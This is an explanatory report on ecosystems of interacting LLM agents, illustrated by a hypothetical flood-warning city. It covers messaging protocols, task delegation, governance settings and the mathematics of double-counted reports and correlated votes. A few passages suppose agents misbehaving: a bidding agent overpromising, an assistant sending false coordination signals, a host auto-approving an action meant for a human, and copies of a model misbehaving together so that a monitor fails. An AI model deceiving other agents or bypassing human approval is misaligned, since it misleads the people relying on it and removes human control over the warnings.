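# Ecosystems of interacting AI agents: how specialised agents exchange information, solve problems together and work with people

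## What an ecosystem of AI agents is

An ecosystem of AI agents is a group of AI programs, often with different tasks and owners, that affect one another by exchanging messages or acting on the same environment. Each program runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, and most specialise in a particular task, such as following the weather or reading social media. People are also part of the ecosystem. They own the agents, receive their output, and approve or reject some of their proposals.

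### A river city before a storm

A hypothetical example shows how the parts work together. Forecasters expect a storm to reach a riverside city by evening, and four agents are working there from early afternoon.

The weather agent collects forecasts, official warnings and river levels, and runs software that estimates from them when the river will overflow. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026), a design for controlling city drains, includes a similar monitor that checks for new warnings every ten minutes. The weather agent can't observe the streets, but the social media agent can find signs of flooding there in posts and photographs. A picture of a flooded underpass may appear online before any gauge registers the water. However, the social media agent has no forecast, and the picture may date from last year's flood. The traffic agent receives data from road sensors and can retime signals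 or close a bridge. The public-messaging agent can word a warning and queue it for every phone in a district, but it relies on the other three agents for all its information about the flood.

A human duty officer decides whether the warning goes out, when, and to which districts. Arnal, Anspoks and colleagues point out in *Are we talking just a bit of water out of bank?* that an officer who warns on a small chance of flooding will miss fewer floods but raise more false alarms. They interviewed duty officers at the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England and splits the job between two people. One receives and processes the forecasts, and the other works out what they mean locally and coordinates the warnings. Both do this on top of their ordinary work, on call for a week at a time. They use two scenarios for the coming days, a "best estimate", which guides where and when to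 warn, and a "reasonable worst case", which guides preparation. The Environment Agency's *Advances in flood forecasting* (2024) describes a newer tool, an alert to every mobile phone in an area where lives are at risk. The first such alert for a flood went out in the early hours of 23 May 2024.

Nobody in the storm city has the whole picture, and more data would not give it to the officer, because one person can review only so much in a few hours. *SIREN* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of weather agents, divides warning into four stages: identifying the hazard, predicting its course, estimating the harm and choosing a response. A mistake at one stage carries into the next.

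Something similar happened during the Valencia flood of 29 October 2024, which killed 230 people, but with people and agencies in all the roles. *Spain floods expose flaws in Europe's early warning systems* (Donback) reports that Spain's weather service issued its highest alert at 7.36 a.m., but the regional government controlled the phone alerts. According to the Inquirer's timeline, the river authority e-mailed the region just after noon that 264 cubic metres of water a second were running through the Poyo ravine. The region says it then heard nothing between 4.13 and 6.43 p.m., by which time the flow had reached 1,686 cubic metres a second (The Olive Press, 2024). The phone alert went out at about 8 p.m.

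Claims Journal's *Spain’s Hurricane Katrina Moment Saw Officials Ignoring Warnings* (2024) describes national agencies that do not always communicate with each other. But later reporting on the inquiry, in inspain.news' *Valencia flood inquiry report raises fresh questions over what officials knew*, suggests that relevant warnings were inside the regional system well before the worst of the flood, so a failure to pass on information may not fully explain what went wrong. Agents that relay river readings within seconds could close a gap in the afternoon's e-mails, but they might not help an official to act on a warning that has already arrived, which is probably a harder problem.

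### Agents and their parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, defines an agent as a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the result. The report uses "plan" to mean output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and makes no claim about whether the program understands.

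In one turn of its loop, the weather agent might plan to fetch the latest river forecast, send the request, and receive a file that is six hours old. A fixed script would forward the file anyway, but the agent can detect the old date, try another source, and mark its estimate as doubtful if it can't find a newer file. This flexibility makes agents useful in a storm, but it also makes them hard to test beforehand because nobody can list everything they might do.

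The language model does the planning. The harness is the software around it that runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it, as it does in the storm city, where the phone alert waits for the duty officer. Reid and colleagues call extras such as memory and access to particular services the scaffold. Ni and colleagues treat the use of past cases as part of the harness, and this wider sense is more convenient. Ni and colleagues' weather agent has four versions. One ignores past events, one looks up similar cases, one distils old cases into reusable procedures, and one uses them to train predictive models. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore differ a good deal.

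A tool is anything the harness lets the agent use, such as a database, a map or the phone alert system. Tools can supply much of the expertise. In *Community HydroAgent* (2026), a design for flood forecasting, a conventional hydrological model does the river calculations. The language model handles related tasks, such as judging what type of flood is coming and preparing the bulletin, and people review the result.

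Every agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that authorises its work. The weather agent's principal may be the national weather service, and the traffic agent's may be a roads authority. The two agents' actions can conflict even if neither has information about the other's principal.

An orchestrator is an agent that directs others. It divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *ContextGuard* (2026), a study of how language models use the material in their instructions, includes a sample prompt for an orchestrator that manages floods. This agent takes reports from hydrology, infrastructure and social agents and has the final say over evacuation. One rule requires it to order an evacuation immediately if the hydrology agent reports a critical flood level and the social agent reports panic. The prompt is only a sample, but a flood at night, when the danger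 is greatest, might never trigger this rule because people who are asleep do not panic online.

Peer agents deal with one another without a fixed superior. *MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol (a shared set of rules for messages) for such agents. Its examples include relatives' agents planning a family holiday and different legal teams' agents drafting one contract, where nobody has the authority to give orders to all sides. The storm city is in the same position if the weather service and the roads authority each run their own agent and neither answers to the other.

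### Where an ecosystem begins

Suppose the city replaced its four agents with a single one that could use the weather feed, the social media search, the road sensors and the alert system as tools. It would do much the same work, with one loop and one running record of the task. With four agents, a misreading by one becomes an input to another, which may have no access to the reasoning behind it. Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent when more than one agent runs and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Two copies of the same agent count as two, since each runs with its own context.

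One agent can affect another without sending it a message. If the traffic agent closes a bridge, queues form and drivers post angry pictures, which the social media agent may count as signs of flooding at the bridge. If the weather agent then raises its estimate because of the social media agent's report, it is treating the effects of the city's own bridge closure as evidence of flooding.

An agent can also create helpers, as commercial coding agents already do when they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. A team like this has one owner, who can rewrite every member's instructions, and its members serve no competing interests. The storm city's agents may have several owners, and the roads authority would rather keep the bridge open while the flood officer would rather close it. Findings about misunderstanding in teams of helpers should therefore apply to ecosystems better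 than findings about conflict.

An ecosystem of agents also differs from a simulation of people. Researchers sometimes prompt language models to play the residents of a town to learn how real residents might respond to a warning. Such a simulation succeeds if it resembles people. The agents in the storm city send messages to real phones and close roads rather than imitating anyone, so they succeed if residents get out of the way of the water.

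### Three settings

The duty officer's options for dealing with a faulty agent depend on who governs it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for systems of agents, according to the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. The city runs all four, sets their instructions and permissions, and can stop any of them. It can also read every log, which would make a dispute like Valencia's over which readings arrived in the afternoon far easier to settle. Agents run by one organisation can still make mistakes. For example, the weather agent might write "serious flooding possible near the station", and the messaging agent might turn that into an evacuation notice. Reid and colleagues list free-text hand-offs among the conditions that make failure more likely, even within a single organisation.

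In federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents under shared rules. In this version of the storm, the weather agent belongs to the national weather service, the traffic agent to the roads authority and the social media agent to a private firm, while the city keeps only the messaging agent. An agreement sets the message format and who may request a phone alert. No party can inspect or halt another's agents unless the agreement allows it. Even with a common format, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. The weather service might use "red" to mean danger to life somewhere in the region, while the traffic agent might treat it as grounds for closing every bridge. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, so two departments in one city hall can form a federation.

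Open environments have no common authority. The storm city is in one when residents' personal assistants ask the messaging agent which schools are shut, when hotels' booking agents deal with the assistants of people who are leaving, and when some of the posts that the social media agent reads come from other agents. These parties have not agreed to any shared rules, and the city may not be able to tell whose agent it is dealing with, or whether an account belongs to an agent. The city can then trust them only on the basis of checks, and it cannot use most of the safeguards that work inside one organisation.

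Reid and colleagues describe the move into a wider setting as an organisation's own decision about deployment. They also warn that a service built for human customers changes setting as soon as a customer sends an agent in their place. The warning seems to fit a public body better than the first description does, since a city can hardly turn away residents' software during a flood.

The storm city example is more advanced than most systems now in use. When Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found few systems of deliberately connected agents, with coding the main exception. Elsewhere, one agent typically handed a whole case to the next, often with only one active at a time, and different employees' agents interacted by accident through shared documents and calendars. The consultation covered a selection of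 firms and the market is changing quickly, so the findings may not apply to other firms or stay current.

### From distributed artificial intelligence to language models

Long before language models existed, researchers studied how separate programs could solve a problem together. Distributed artificial intelligence emerged as a field in 1975, and its American workshops ran from 1978 to 1994. It drew on sociology, economics and management science, whereas earlier AI had drawn mostly on psychology. Some of its researchers worked on distributed problem solving, which meant splitting a task among programs with a common goal and combining their partial answers. Others studied multi-agent systems, in which programs could have goals and interests of their own. Engineers tried the ideas on electricity networks, telecommunications and trading. Those agents exchanged messages in specially designed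 languages. Language models can read text that wasn't written for them, so agents from different makers can now exchange information without a special language, though this creates new misunderstandings. Reid and colleagues report that the abilities of agents built on language models began to rise rapidly in late 2024, above all in software engineering, and credit much of the rise to training that rewards models for results a computer can check.

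### Kinds of evidence

A technical design shows a way to connect the parts, but it is weaker evidence of how the system will perform on a night of heavy rain. *From Rule-based to Agentic* describes a ten-minute monitor intended for live use, but the study collected the warnings for a fixed period in a single run. Theory is good for working out what must follow from stated assumptions, such as when two agents with different aims will both gain from honest reports, but somebody still has to check whether the assumptions hold in the city.

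Scoring weather agents and social media agents against known answers measures the quality of the information they bring into the ecosystem, but not how other agents will use it. To study that, researchers run controlled experiments on groups of agents, changing one condition at a time. These experiments give the best evidence of cause, but they lack realism. Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between the simplified simulations in use and what happens after deployment.

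Observing running systems is realistic but gives researchers little control. The public record is also biased towards dramatic failures, because firms worry about their reputations and keep the subtler ones in-house. Studies of people are the only direct evidence on the duty officer. Interviews can show how officers reach a decision, but they are a poor way to measure how many reach it that way. Arnal and colleagues, who interviewed six, gave no frequencies for that reason. Proposals for rules set out what the people who wrote them fear and what they would do about it, but a proposed safeguard is evidence of safety only once somebody has tried it on working agents.

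## How agents find one another, pass messages and divide work

The weather agent's forecast is useful only if it reaches the agents and people who can act on it. Engineers have designed several channels for sharing such information, and the city facing the storm could use all of them in one evening.

### Four channels

In direct messaging, one agent sends a message to another and usually waits for a reply. The weather agent sends the latest river level to the traffic agent, which confirms that it has the figure. This keeps the exchange private and leaves a simple log of senders and recipients. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly. For n agents it is n(n − 1)/2, which is 6 for the city's four agents and 190 for twenty. Agents can also end up with different information. If the weather agent lowers its estimate at four o'clock and sends the new figure only to the traffic agent, the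 public-messaging agent will keep drafting a warning from the old one.

An ordered group channel delivers every message to every member in the same sequence. Typically a central service numbers the messages, and each agent handles them in numerical order. If the weather agent posts an alert and then withdraws it, no agent can receive the withdrawal first and then act on the alert. Most of the expense comes from reading, because every word a language model reads costs money. When each of n agents posts once, together they process n(n − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 380 for twenty. A false report also reaches everyone at once, though only experiments can measure how much harm that does.

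With a shared store, agents read and write a common record. The weather agent writes "Mill Bridge gauge, 3.9 metres, 3.10 p.m.", and the messaging agent reads the entry when it starts drafting, perhaps an hour later. The two agents don't have to run at the same time or know about each other, and an agent that joins late can catch up by reading. However, an entry may be out of date by the time an agent reads it, and agents can overwrite each other's work. For example, the traffic agent and the weather agent might both open the entry for Mill Bridge. If the traffic agent adds "closed to cars" and the weather agent then saves its older copy with a new river level, the closure disappears from the record, even though both updates were correct.

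The idea of a shared workspace comes from the blackboard systems of the 1970s. Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, had separate modules for sounds, words and phrases, which posted hypotheses on a common blackboard and built on those of other modules. A hypothesis about a word could help identify an unclear sound, and vice versa.

Agents can subscribe to an item and be notified whenever it changes, so they don't have to keep checking it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, supports such subscriptions, and its guide for Python programmers includes a small task board as an example. When an agent marks a task as done, the program updates the board and notifies the subscribers. According to the MCP documentation, the notice contains the address of the changed item and the subscription number, so the subscriber still has to read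 the item to find out its new value.

The weakness of subscription is that the subscriber can't tell why no messages have arrived. If the duty officer's screen shows no new river alerts for forty minutes, the river may be steady or the connection may have failed. The July changes to the Model Context Protocol (2026) make this more pressing, because the new version no longer redelivers messages that a client missed when a web connection broke. An agent that subscribes to a river gauge should therefore probably also read the gauge at fixed intervals.

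### Two ways to divide the work

An orchestrator divides work centrally. If the goal is to warn the riverside districts by five o'clock, it asks the weather agent for the likely flood area, the social media agent for reports from the streets, and the traffic agent for open routes. It waits for the answers, resolves any contradictions and passes the result to the messaging agent. This makes it easy to see which agent is doing what and when the job is finished. But the orchestrator needs accurate information about every agent's abilities and workload, and all the work stops if the orchestrator fails.

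In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue that orchestration suits a single organisation but not agents with independent owners. Popular software for building teams of agents, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, supplies the roles, the hand-offs and the rule for when to stop. A roads authority, for example, has no reason to accept a role that another organisation's software assigns to its agent.

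The contract net lets agents divide tasks by negotiation. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, specified it for networks of cooperating computers and demonstrated it on a distributed sensing problem, where scattered sensors each pick up part of a scene. It addresses what Smith calls the connection problem, which is how to match a computer that has work waiting with an idle one that can do it.

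In the storm city, the traffic agent might have to check whether the Mill Street underpass is flooded. It announces the task to the other agents, with a ten-minute deadline and a requirement that bidders have recent pictures. The social media agent bids to answer in eight minutes from residents' photographs. A drone company's agent bids to answer in five minutes from live video, and a third agent doesn't bid because it is busy. The traffic agent awards the task to the drone company's agent, which does the work and reports back. The agents don't need a central list of who is free, because each one indicates its own availability when a task is announced.

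Negotiation takes time, so it is not worthwhile for a task that would take two seconds. Announcing every task to every agent can also clog the network. Idle agents can reduce the number of messages by telling likely managers that they are available. The agent announcing a task may also be unable to state its priorities. The traffic agent might have accepted a slower answer that was more certain, but each bidder offered only one combination of speed and certainty. A later version of the protocol therefore allows further rounds of bids.

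*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) presents the contract net as a framework for distributed problem solving, in which the programs share a goal. The storm city's agents may have different goals. If the drone company earns a fee for each award, its agent gains by promising five minutes and taking fifteen, and the announce, bid and award steps do not prevent this.

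### The first standard for agents' messages

By the 1990s, researchers wanted agents from different makers to be able to negotiate in this way. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) issued its first call for technologies in October 1996 (FIPA, 1996) and planned to write specifications during 1997.

FIPA gave each message a type that states its purpose. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, a history of agents that also presents a commercial platform, explain that in such languages one agent could not trigger a function inside another, as parts of an ordinary program do. It could only inform the other agent of something or request an action, and the other could refuse. Another type of message, the "call for proposal", opened a negotiation. It states the action wanted and the conditions on it, and may also name the protocol that the parties will follow (FIPA,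 2000). One of these protocols was the contract net (FIPA, 2001).

The implementation in JADE, a software toolkit for building agents, includes a component called *ContractNetInitiator* with separate procedures for reports of success and failure. A third procedure handles any message that belongs to the conversation but breaks the protocol's order, such as a result from an agent that never won the task.

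FIPA's standard defined message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so an agent should "inform" another only of what it believed. Critics objected that nobody could verify from outside what an agent believed or intended. Agents also had to use words in the same sense, so researchers wrote ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a subject. An ontology for floods would specify whether "river level" meant height above the riverbed or above sea level.

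Wooldridge and colleagues say that multi-agent systems never caught on as a general way to build software. Users couldn't easily tell an agent what they wanted, programs handled ordinary language badly, computers were too weak, and the tools didn't fit the way programmers worked. Several contributors to their report work for Fetch.ai, which sells a solution to the tools problem, but the other reasons are convincing regardless. Language models have eased the language problem, but they may make it harder to notice when agents use a term differently. An older program would reject a term outside its vocabulary, while a language model will usually assume a plausible meaning and continue.

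### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent connects to its tools. According to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*, Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now looks after it. The project released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor guide to the number of agents in use, since one developer's automated tests can fetch the same kit many times a day.

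In MCP, a "server" is a service that offers something to agents, and the "host" is the application that contains the agent. The storm city's weather agent might use one server for river gauges and another for the flood model. A server can offer resources (data such as the gauge readings), tools (functions such as running the flood model) and prompts (templates for common requests). The host can send a discovery request, and the server returns the protocol versions and features it supports. The host can then request the list of tools. The list states how long the host may keep it, so the agent doesn't have to request it again before every call.

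Until July, a host and a server began with a handshake and then kept a session open. Now each request includes the protocol version and the host's abilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. This should help when demand jumps and machines fail. If a job takes several requests, the server can issue a reference, which the language model includes in its next call. The project's developers prefer this because the reference is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another.

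The new version also changes how a tool requests input from a person. Suppose the messaging agent calls the alert tool with a draft warning. The server can reply with a request for input: "Send to 14,000 phones in Riverside and Old Town?" The host shows this question to the duty officer and then repeats the original call with the officer's answer attached, so the connection does not have to stay open while the officer decides.

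Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design meant to keep servers apart from one another. The host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only what it needs, so the gauge server can't read the messages about evacuation. These protections depend on how well the host is built. The Model Context Protocol overview requires hosts to obtain consent before they use any tool, but states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. A poorly built host could automatically answer "yes" to the alert server's question.

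### The Agent2Agent protocol

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), traces its history. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it in August, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. An agent can take on a task through A2A and call its own tools through MCP.

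Under A2A, the traffic agent gets no access to the social media agent's model, memory or plans, which suits agents with different owners. It can read an agent card, a file that the social media agent's owner publishes at a standard web address. The card lists the agent's name, a description, its skills with examples, the ways to connect to it in order of preference, and how a caller proves its identity. The traffic agent uses the first connection on the list that it supports. If it doesn't know which web address to try, it can consult a registry of cards.

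An agent's owner writes its card, so a claimed skill such as "flood photograph verification" may never have been tested. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that the stable version added cryptographic signatures. A signature can establish who issued a card, but tracking whether an agent does good work would need an additional reputation system.

Each piece of work in A2A is a task with an identifying number and a state that changes as the work proceeds. Suppose the traffic agent asks the social media agent to find out whether the underpass has flooded. The task is "submitted" when the social media agent acknowledges it and "working" once the search begins. Mill Street has two underpasses, so the task moves to "input required" until the traffic agent specifies one. It would also pause, as "authorisation required", if the search needed a permission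 that the traffic agent hadn't given. The task ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected", which means the agent declined the job, according to Lossless Group notes. The ninth state, "unspecified", is only a technical placeholder. A finished task can't restart, and any further message to it produces an error.

The agents' messages consist of parts, and each part holds text, a file's raw contents, a web address or structured data. The finished product, such as a short report with two photographs, is called an "artifact".

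The traffic agent can follow the task by checking its state at intervals, by keeping a connection open and receiving updates as they happen, or by giving the social media agent an address to send updates to. The last option suits long jobs, but the same update may arrive twice because the sender should retry when a delivery seems to fail. Software that counts flood reports therefore has to check for repeats. Ghumare also warns that a request normally waits until the task ends or pauses. That is reasonable for a five-second answer, but the connection may close before a twenty-minute search finishes.

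The Agentic AI Foundation says that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that companies already use it in supply chains, finance and phones. Huawei has adopted it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps, and WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way to let them start messages and calls. These are mostly arrangements between a few known companies, so they give little indication of how the protocol would perform between strangers in an emergency.

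### Signals that warn of a crowd

Agents can exchange valid messages and still get in one another's way. Chopra (2025), in *Levels of Agentic Coordination*, compares this to drivers who cause a traffic jam on a quiet road because they all followed an app's advice to take it. In the storm city, thousands of residents' assistants might each work out that the north bridge is the fastest way out at five o'clock.

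Chopra and colleagues propose the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which an agent sends its decision along with a "sensitivity", which describes how the decision would change if conditions changed. For example, one assistant might send "leaving by the north bridge at five; if the wait passes twenty minutes, will leave at seven". Other assistants can then estimate how the crowd will respond to a queue before one forms.

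The protocol runs in rounds. An agent collects the decisions and sensitivities of its neighbours, meaning the agents to which it has a direct link. It makes its own decision and sends it out with a sensitivity of its own. It then combines the neighbours' sensitivities and uses them to adjust a coordination variable, which is a value that guides its next decision. The rule for the adjustment is

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

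where θ is the coordination variable, t is the round, g is the combined signal from the neighbours and η is the size of the step. Suppose θ is the share of cars that should use the north bridge, currently 80%. If the neighbours' signals amount to 30 percentage points too many and η is one half, the share falls by 15 points to 65%. When the sensitivities are in words, a language model does the combining. For tasks in which everyone must settle on one answer, the protocol takes the median of all the agents' values, so that a single extreme value has little effect.

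In three simulations, Chopra and colleagues compared this protocol with ordinary messaging, in which agents shared their decisions and reasons. The first was the Beer Game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer order stock from one another. Each sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders, so a small change in demand tends to grow into large swings further up the chain. When customers' demand doubled in the fourth round, agents using the new protocol settled down within three or four rounds, while those using ordinary messaging took more than ten. Total costs were $4,251 with the new protocol and $7,300 with ordinary messaging. When agents expressed sensitivities as numbers instead of words, costs were higher, at $4,680.

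In the second simulation, twelve fishing companies shared the same waters for eight seasons. With the new protocol, the fishery stayed above a critical level for two seasons longer, and the companies avoided the losses they made under ordinary messaging. The protocol delayed the collapse of the fish stock but did not prevent it, although the paper describes the result as a "win-win". In the third simulation, twenty agents, each with its own budget and schedule, tried to agree on a time and price for a cinema trip. With the new protocol, between 70% and 75% of them reached agreement, even when many had no direct link. With ordinary messaging, the share never exceeded 35%.

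The results are promising, but the evidence is fairly weak. Every agent ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and each arrangement had only three to five trials. The new protocol adds both the sensitivities and a procedure for combining them, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For example, in a test of larger groups, up to 200 agents converged in three to nine rounds according to the text, but three to fifteen according to the graph's caption.

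The most serious limitation for the storm city is that the simulations assumed agents would cooperate and keep to the same rounds. To get a clear road, an assistant could announce that it would leave at seven, wait for others to choose the bridge's quieter hours, and then leave at five. Chopra and colleagues list protection against false signals as future work.

### A river alert, field by field

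At 3.10 p.m. the weather agent estimates that the river will probably overflow at Mill Bridge. It sends an alert to the social media agent, which looks for signs of flooding nearby and passes the alert and its findings on to the duty officer. Even this simple alert needs at least six fields.

| Field | In the weather agent's alert | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | River above 4.2 metres, the height of the bank | "Flooding" could mean a wet path or water in houses |
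| Probability | 60% | "Likely" could mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another |
| Period of validity | From 6 to 10 p.m.; replace after the 4.10 p.m. forecast | The officer acts on an estimate that is out of date |
| Place | Mill Bridge gauge, with a map of the streets at risk | The search covers another Mill Street in another town |
| Source | Flood model run at 2 p.m., gauge reading at 3 p.m. | Nobody can check the estimate or spot a broken gauge |
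| Earlier relays | None | One report comes back by another route and looks like two |

The social media agent uses the place and period to narrow its search. By 3.40 it has found three posts about water near the bridge. Two repeat the weather agent's alert, which a local news account had already picked up. The third has a photograph of a puddle in the underpass. The agent should forward the original alert unchanged and add its own finding as a separate record that includes its source and time and notes that two of the posts trace back to the alert.

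Suppose the agents use free text instead. The weather agent writes "Flooding likely at Mill Bridge this evening", and the social media agent tells the officer, "Serious flooding expected at Mill Bridge. Residents are already reporting water." Each message is a fair or nearly fair summary of the one before, but the 60%, the height of the bank and the time of the next forecast have been lost, and the social media agent has added the word "serious" with no basis in the weather agent's message.

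The officer is also likely to count the same evidence twice. A 60% probability that the river will overflow means odds of 3 to 2. If the residents' reports were independent, and twice as likely to appear before a flood as on a night without one, they would double the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Posts that repeat the alert would appear whether or not a flood was coming, so they should leave the figure at 60%. An officer whose threshold for a phone alert was 70% would send it if the reports were independent and wait if they were repeats. The record of earlier relays lets the officer, or the software, tell the two cases apart.

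A2A can carry all six fields as structured data, but the weather service and the city still have to agree on what the fields mean, such as whether "probability" is the chance that the river rises above its bank or that water reaches people's homes. Structured fields also leave out whatever their designers didn't think of, so the alert should have room for free-text remarks such as "debris may be blocking the gauge".

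### What a specification can establish

Engineers can test whether software follows a specification, for example by checking that an agent card is at the right address, that the two sides agree on a version, and that a message to a finished task produces the correct error. If the software passes, the city can reasonably expect its agents to connect with those of the roads authority without special software for each pair.

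Following both protocols does not guarantee a good result. Chopra and colleagues describe agents that hand a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm it. Every message in such a loop could be valid. Similarly, an A2A task counts as "completed" when the agent that did the work reports that it has finished, even if it searched photographs of the wrong underpass. The agents in the storm city could send the warning to the wrong district without any of them breaking either protocol.

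## What theory predicts about interacting agents

Agents can exchange valid messages and still combine them into a wrong conclusion or take conflicting actions based on them. Mathematicians, economists and computer scientists described several of these failures long before language models existed, and short calculations can demonstrate them.

### Counting the same report twice

Suppose the weather agent puts the chance of flooding in Riverside at 30%, and the social media agent then finds photographs of water in the streets. The weight of this evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a flood is coming than if it isn't. If such photographs appear on 60% of evenings before a flood and on 10% of other evenings, the ratio is 6. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio:

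new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A chance of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 6 gives 18 to 7, and 18 out of 25 is 72%.

A third agent, run by a local news site, now relays the same photographs. If the duty officer's software counts this as an independent report, it multiplies the odds by 6 again and gets 108 to 7, or about 94%. But a plain relay adds no evidence, just like the posts that repeated the river alert, so its ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 72%. If the officer's screen showed 94% on 100 such evenings, there would be no flood on about 28 of them, while the officer would expect only 6.

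Some relays do add information. Suppose the news agent tries to remove old pictures, and it passes on 90% of the photographs that appear before a flood but only 45% of those that appear on other evenings. Its report then has a ratio of 2, and the chance rises from 72% to about 84%. So the software shouldn't discard every repeated report. It should use the ratio for the new report given the evidence it already has:

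P(relay | flood, photographs) ÷ P(relay | no flood, photographs)

A record of earlier relays shows which reports need this treatment, but not the 90% or the 45%. A city that has had only three floods since it installed its agents can't estimate such figures well, and even the original 6 would be little more than a guess.

### Majority votes

Five agents look at the same photograph and vote on whether the Mill Street underpass is flooded. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three agents are right, and the probability of this is

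10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

With eleven agents it is about 99%. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved in general that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

Agents that run on the same language model may not be independent, because a dark or blurred picture could mislead all of them in the same way. Suppose that in half of cases the five agents share one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and in the other half they vote independently. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 94%, or about 87%, of cases. Adding agents can't raise this above 90%, because extra agents don't help when they all share one answer.

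The effect on unanimous votes is larger. Five independent agents are all wrong about once in 3,000 cases, so the officer can treat their agreement almost as proof. If they share half their answers, they are all wrong in 10% of cases, and a unanimous vote is right only about 85% of the time.

Voting also lowers accuracy when each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. This could happen in a flood unlike any in the agents' training data, when the officer would most want a second opinion.

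The same reasoning applies when one agent checks another. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one copy of a model starts to misbehave in some situation, other copies are likely to follow. An agent that monitors others should therefore run on a different model, ideally from a different family.

### Two roads out of town

Residents can leave the city by the hill road, which always takes an hour, or by the river road, where the travel time in hours equals the fraction of drivers who use it. If 40% of drivers use the river road, it takes 24 minutes. Each resident's assistant picks the quicker road. Because the river road never takes more than an hour, everybody ends up on it, and every trip takes an hour.

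If a fraction x of the drivers take the river road, the average trip in hours is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1

The average travel time is lowest at x = ½, where half the drivers take 30 minutes and the other half take an hour, for an average of 45 minutes. Nobody's trip is longer than before. But the split is unstable, because any assistant that sends its user along the hill road could save them almost 30 minutes by switching roads.

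Every assistant already knows both travel times, so more information doesn't solve the problem. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed a pair of roads like this in 1920 and proposed a toll. A toll worth 30 minutes of a driver's time would make the roads equally attractive when half the drivers use each, although the drivers would gain nothing unless the city returned the money. Few officials would want to collect a toll from people fleeing a flood, so the city would probably assign roads by district and hope the assistants comply.

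The size of the loss depends on how the river road slows as it fills. Suppose it stays clear until it is nearly full, so that the trip time in hours is the fourth power of the fraction of drivers on it. All the drivers still choose it, and the trip takes an hour. The best arrangement would put about two thirds of them on the river road, where the trip would take 12 minutes, and the average across both roads would be 28 minutes. Roads do tend to jam suddenly, so the first version may understate the loss. It may also overstate it, because it assumes that every assistant tries only to shorten its own user's trip.

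### Confirmations without end

At five o'clock, the traffic agent is supposed to close Mill Bridge and the messaging agent is supposed to direct residents to the north bridge. If only the traffic agent acts, drivers will arrive at a closed bridge with no directions, and if only the messaging agent acts, they will crowd onto the north bridge for no reason. Neither agent should act unless the other will, but the network loses one message in ten.

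The messaging agent sends the plan but can't tell whether it arrived, so the traffic agent confirms. The traffic agent then can't tell whether its confirmation arrived, so it needs a confirmation of the confirmation. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through messengers the enemy may capture.

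No finite exchange of messages over an unreliable channel can guarantee that two agents act together. Suppose some fixed series of messages did. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must act either way. The receiver must then also act without it, or one agent would act alone. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the agents can drop it. The same reasoning applies to the message before it, and eventually to all of them, which would leave the agents acting together with no communication at all. The agents lack common knowledge, where each knows the plan, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, and every confirmation that arrives adds only one more level.

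With a loss rate of 10%, extra confirmations bring little benefit:

| Rule | Both act | One acts alone | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messaging agent sends the plan and acts; the traffic agent acts if the plan arrives | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| The traffic agent confirms and acts; the messaging agent acts only if the confirmation arrives | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| The messaging agent sends a second confirmation and acts; the traffic agent acts only if that arrives | 72.9% | 8.1% | 19% |

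Sending copies works much better. If the messaging agent sends the plan three times and then acts, the traffic agent will miss all three only once in a thousand attempts, provided the losses are independent. They may not be in a storm, when a single failed mast could lose every copy. The proof rules out certainty but still allows a risk small enough to accept, which is all most engineers need.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

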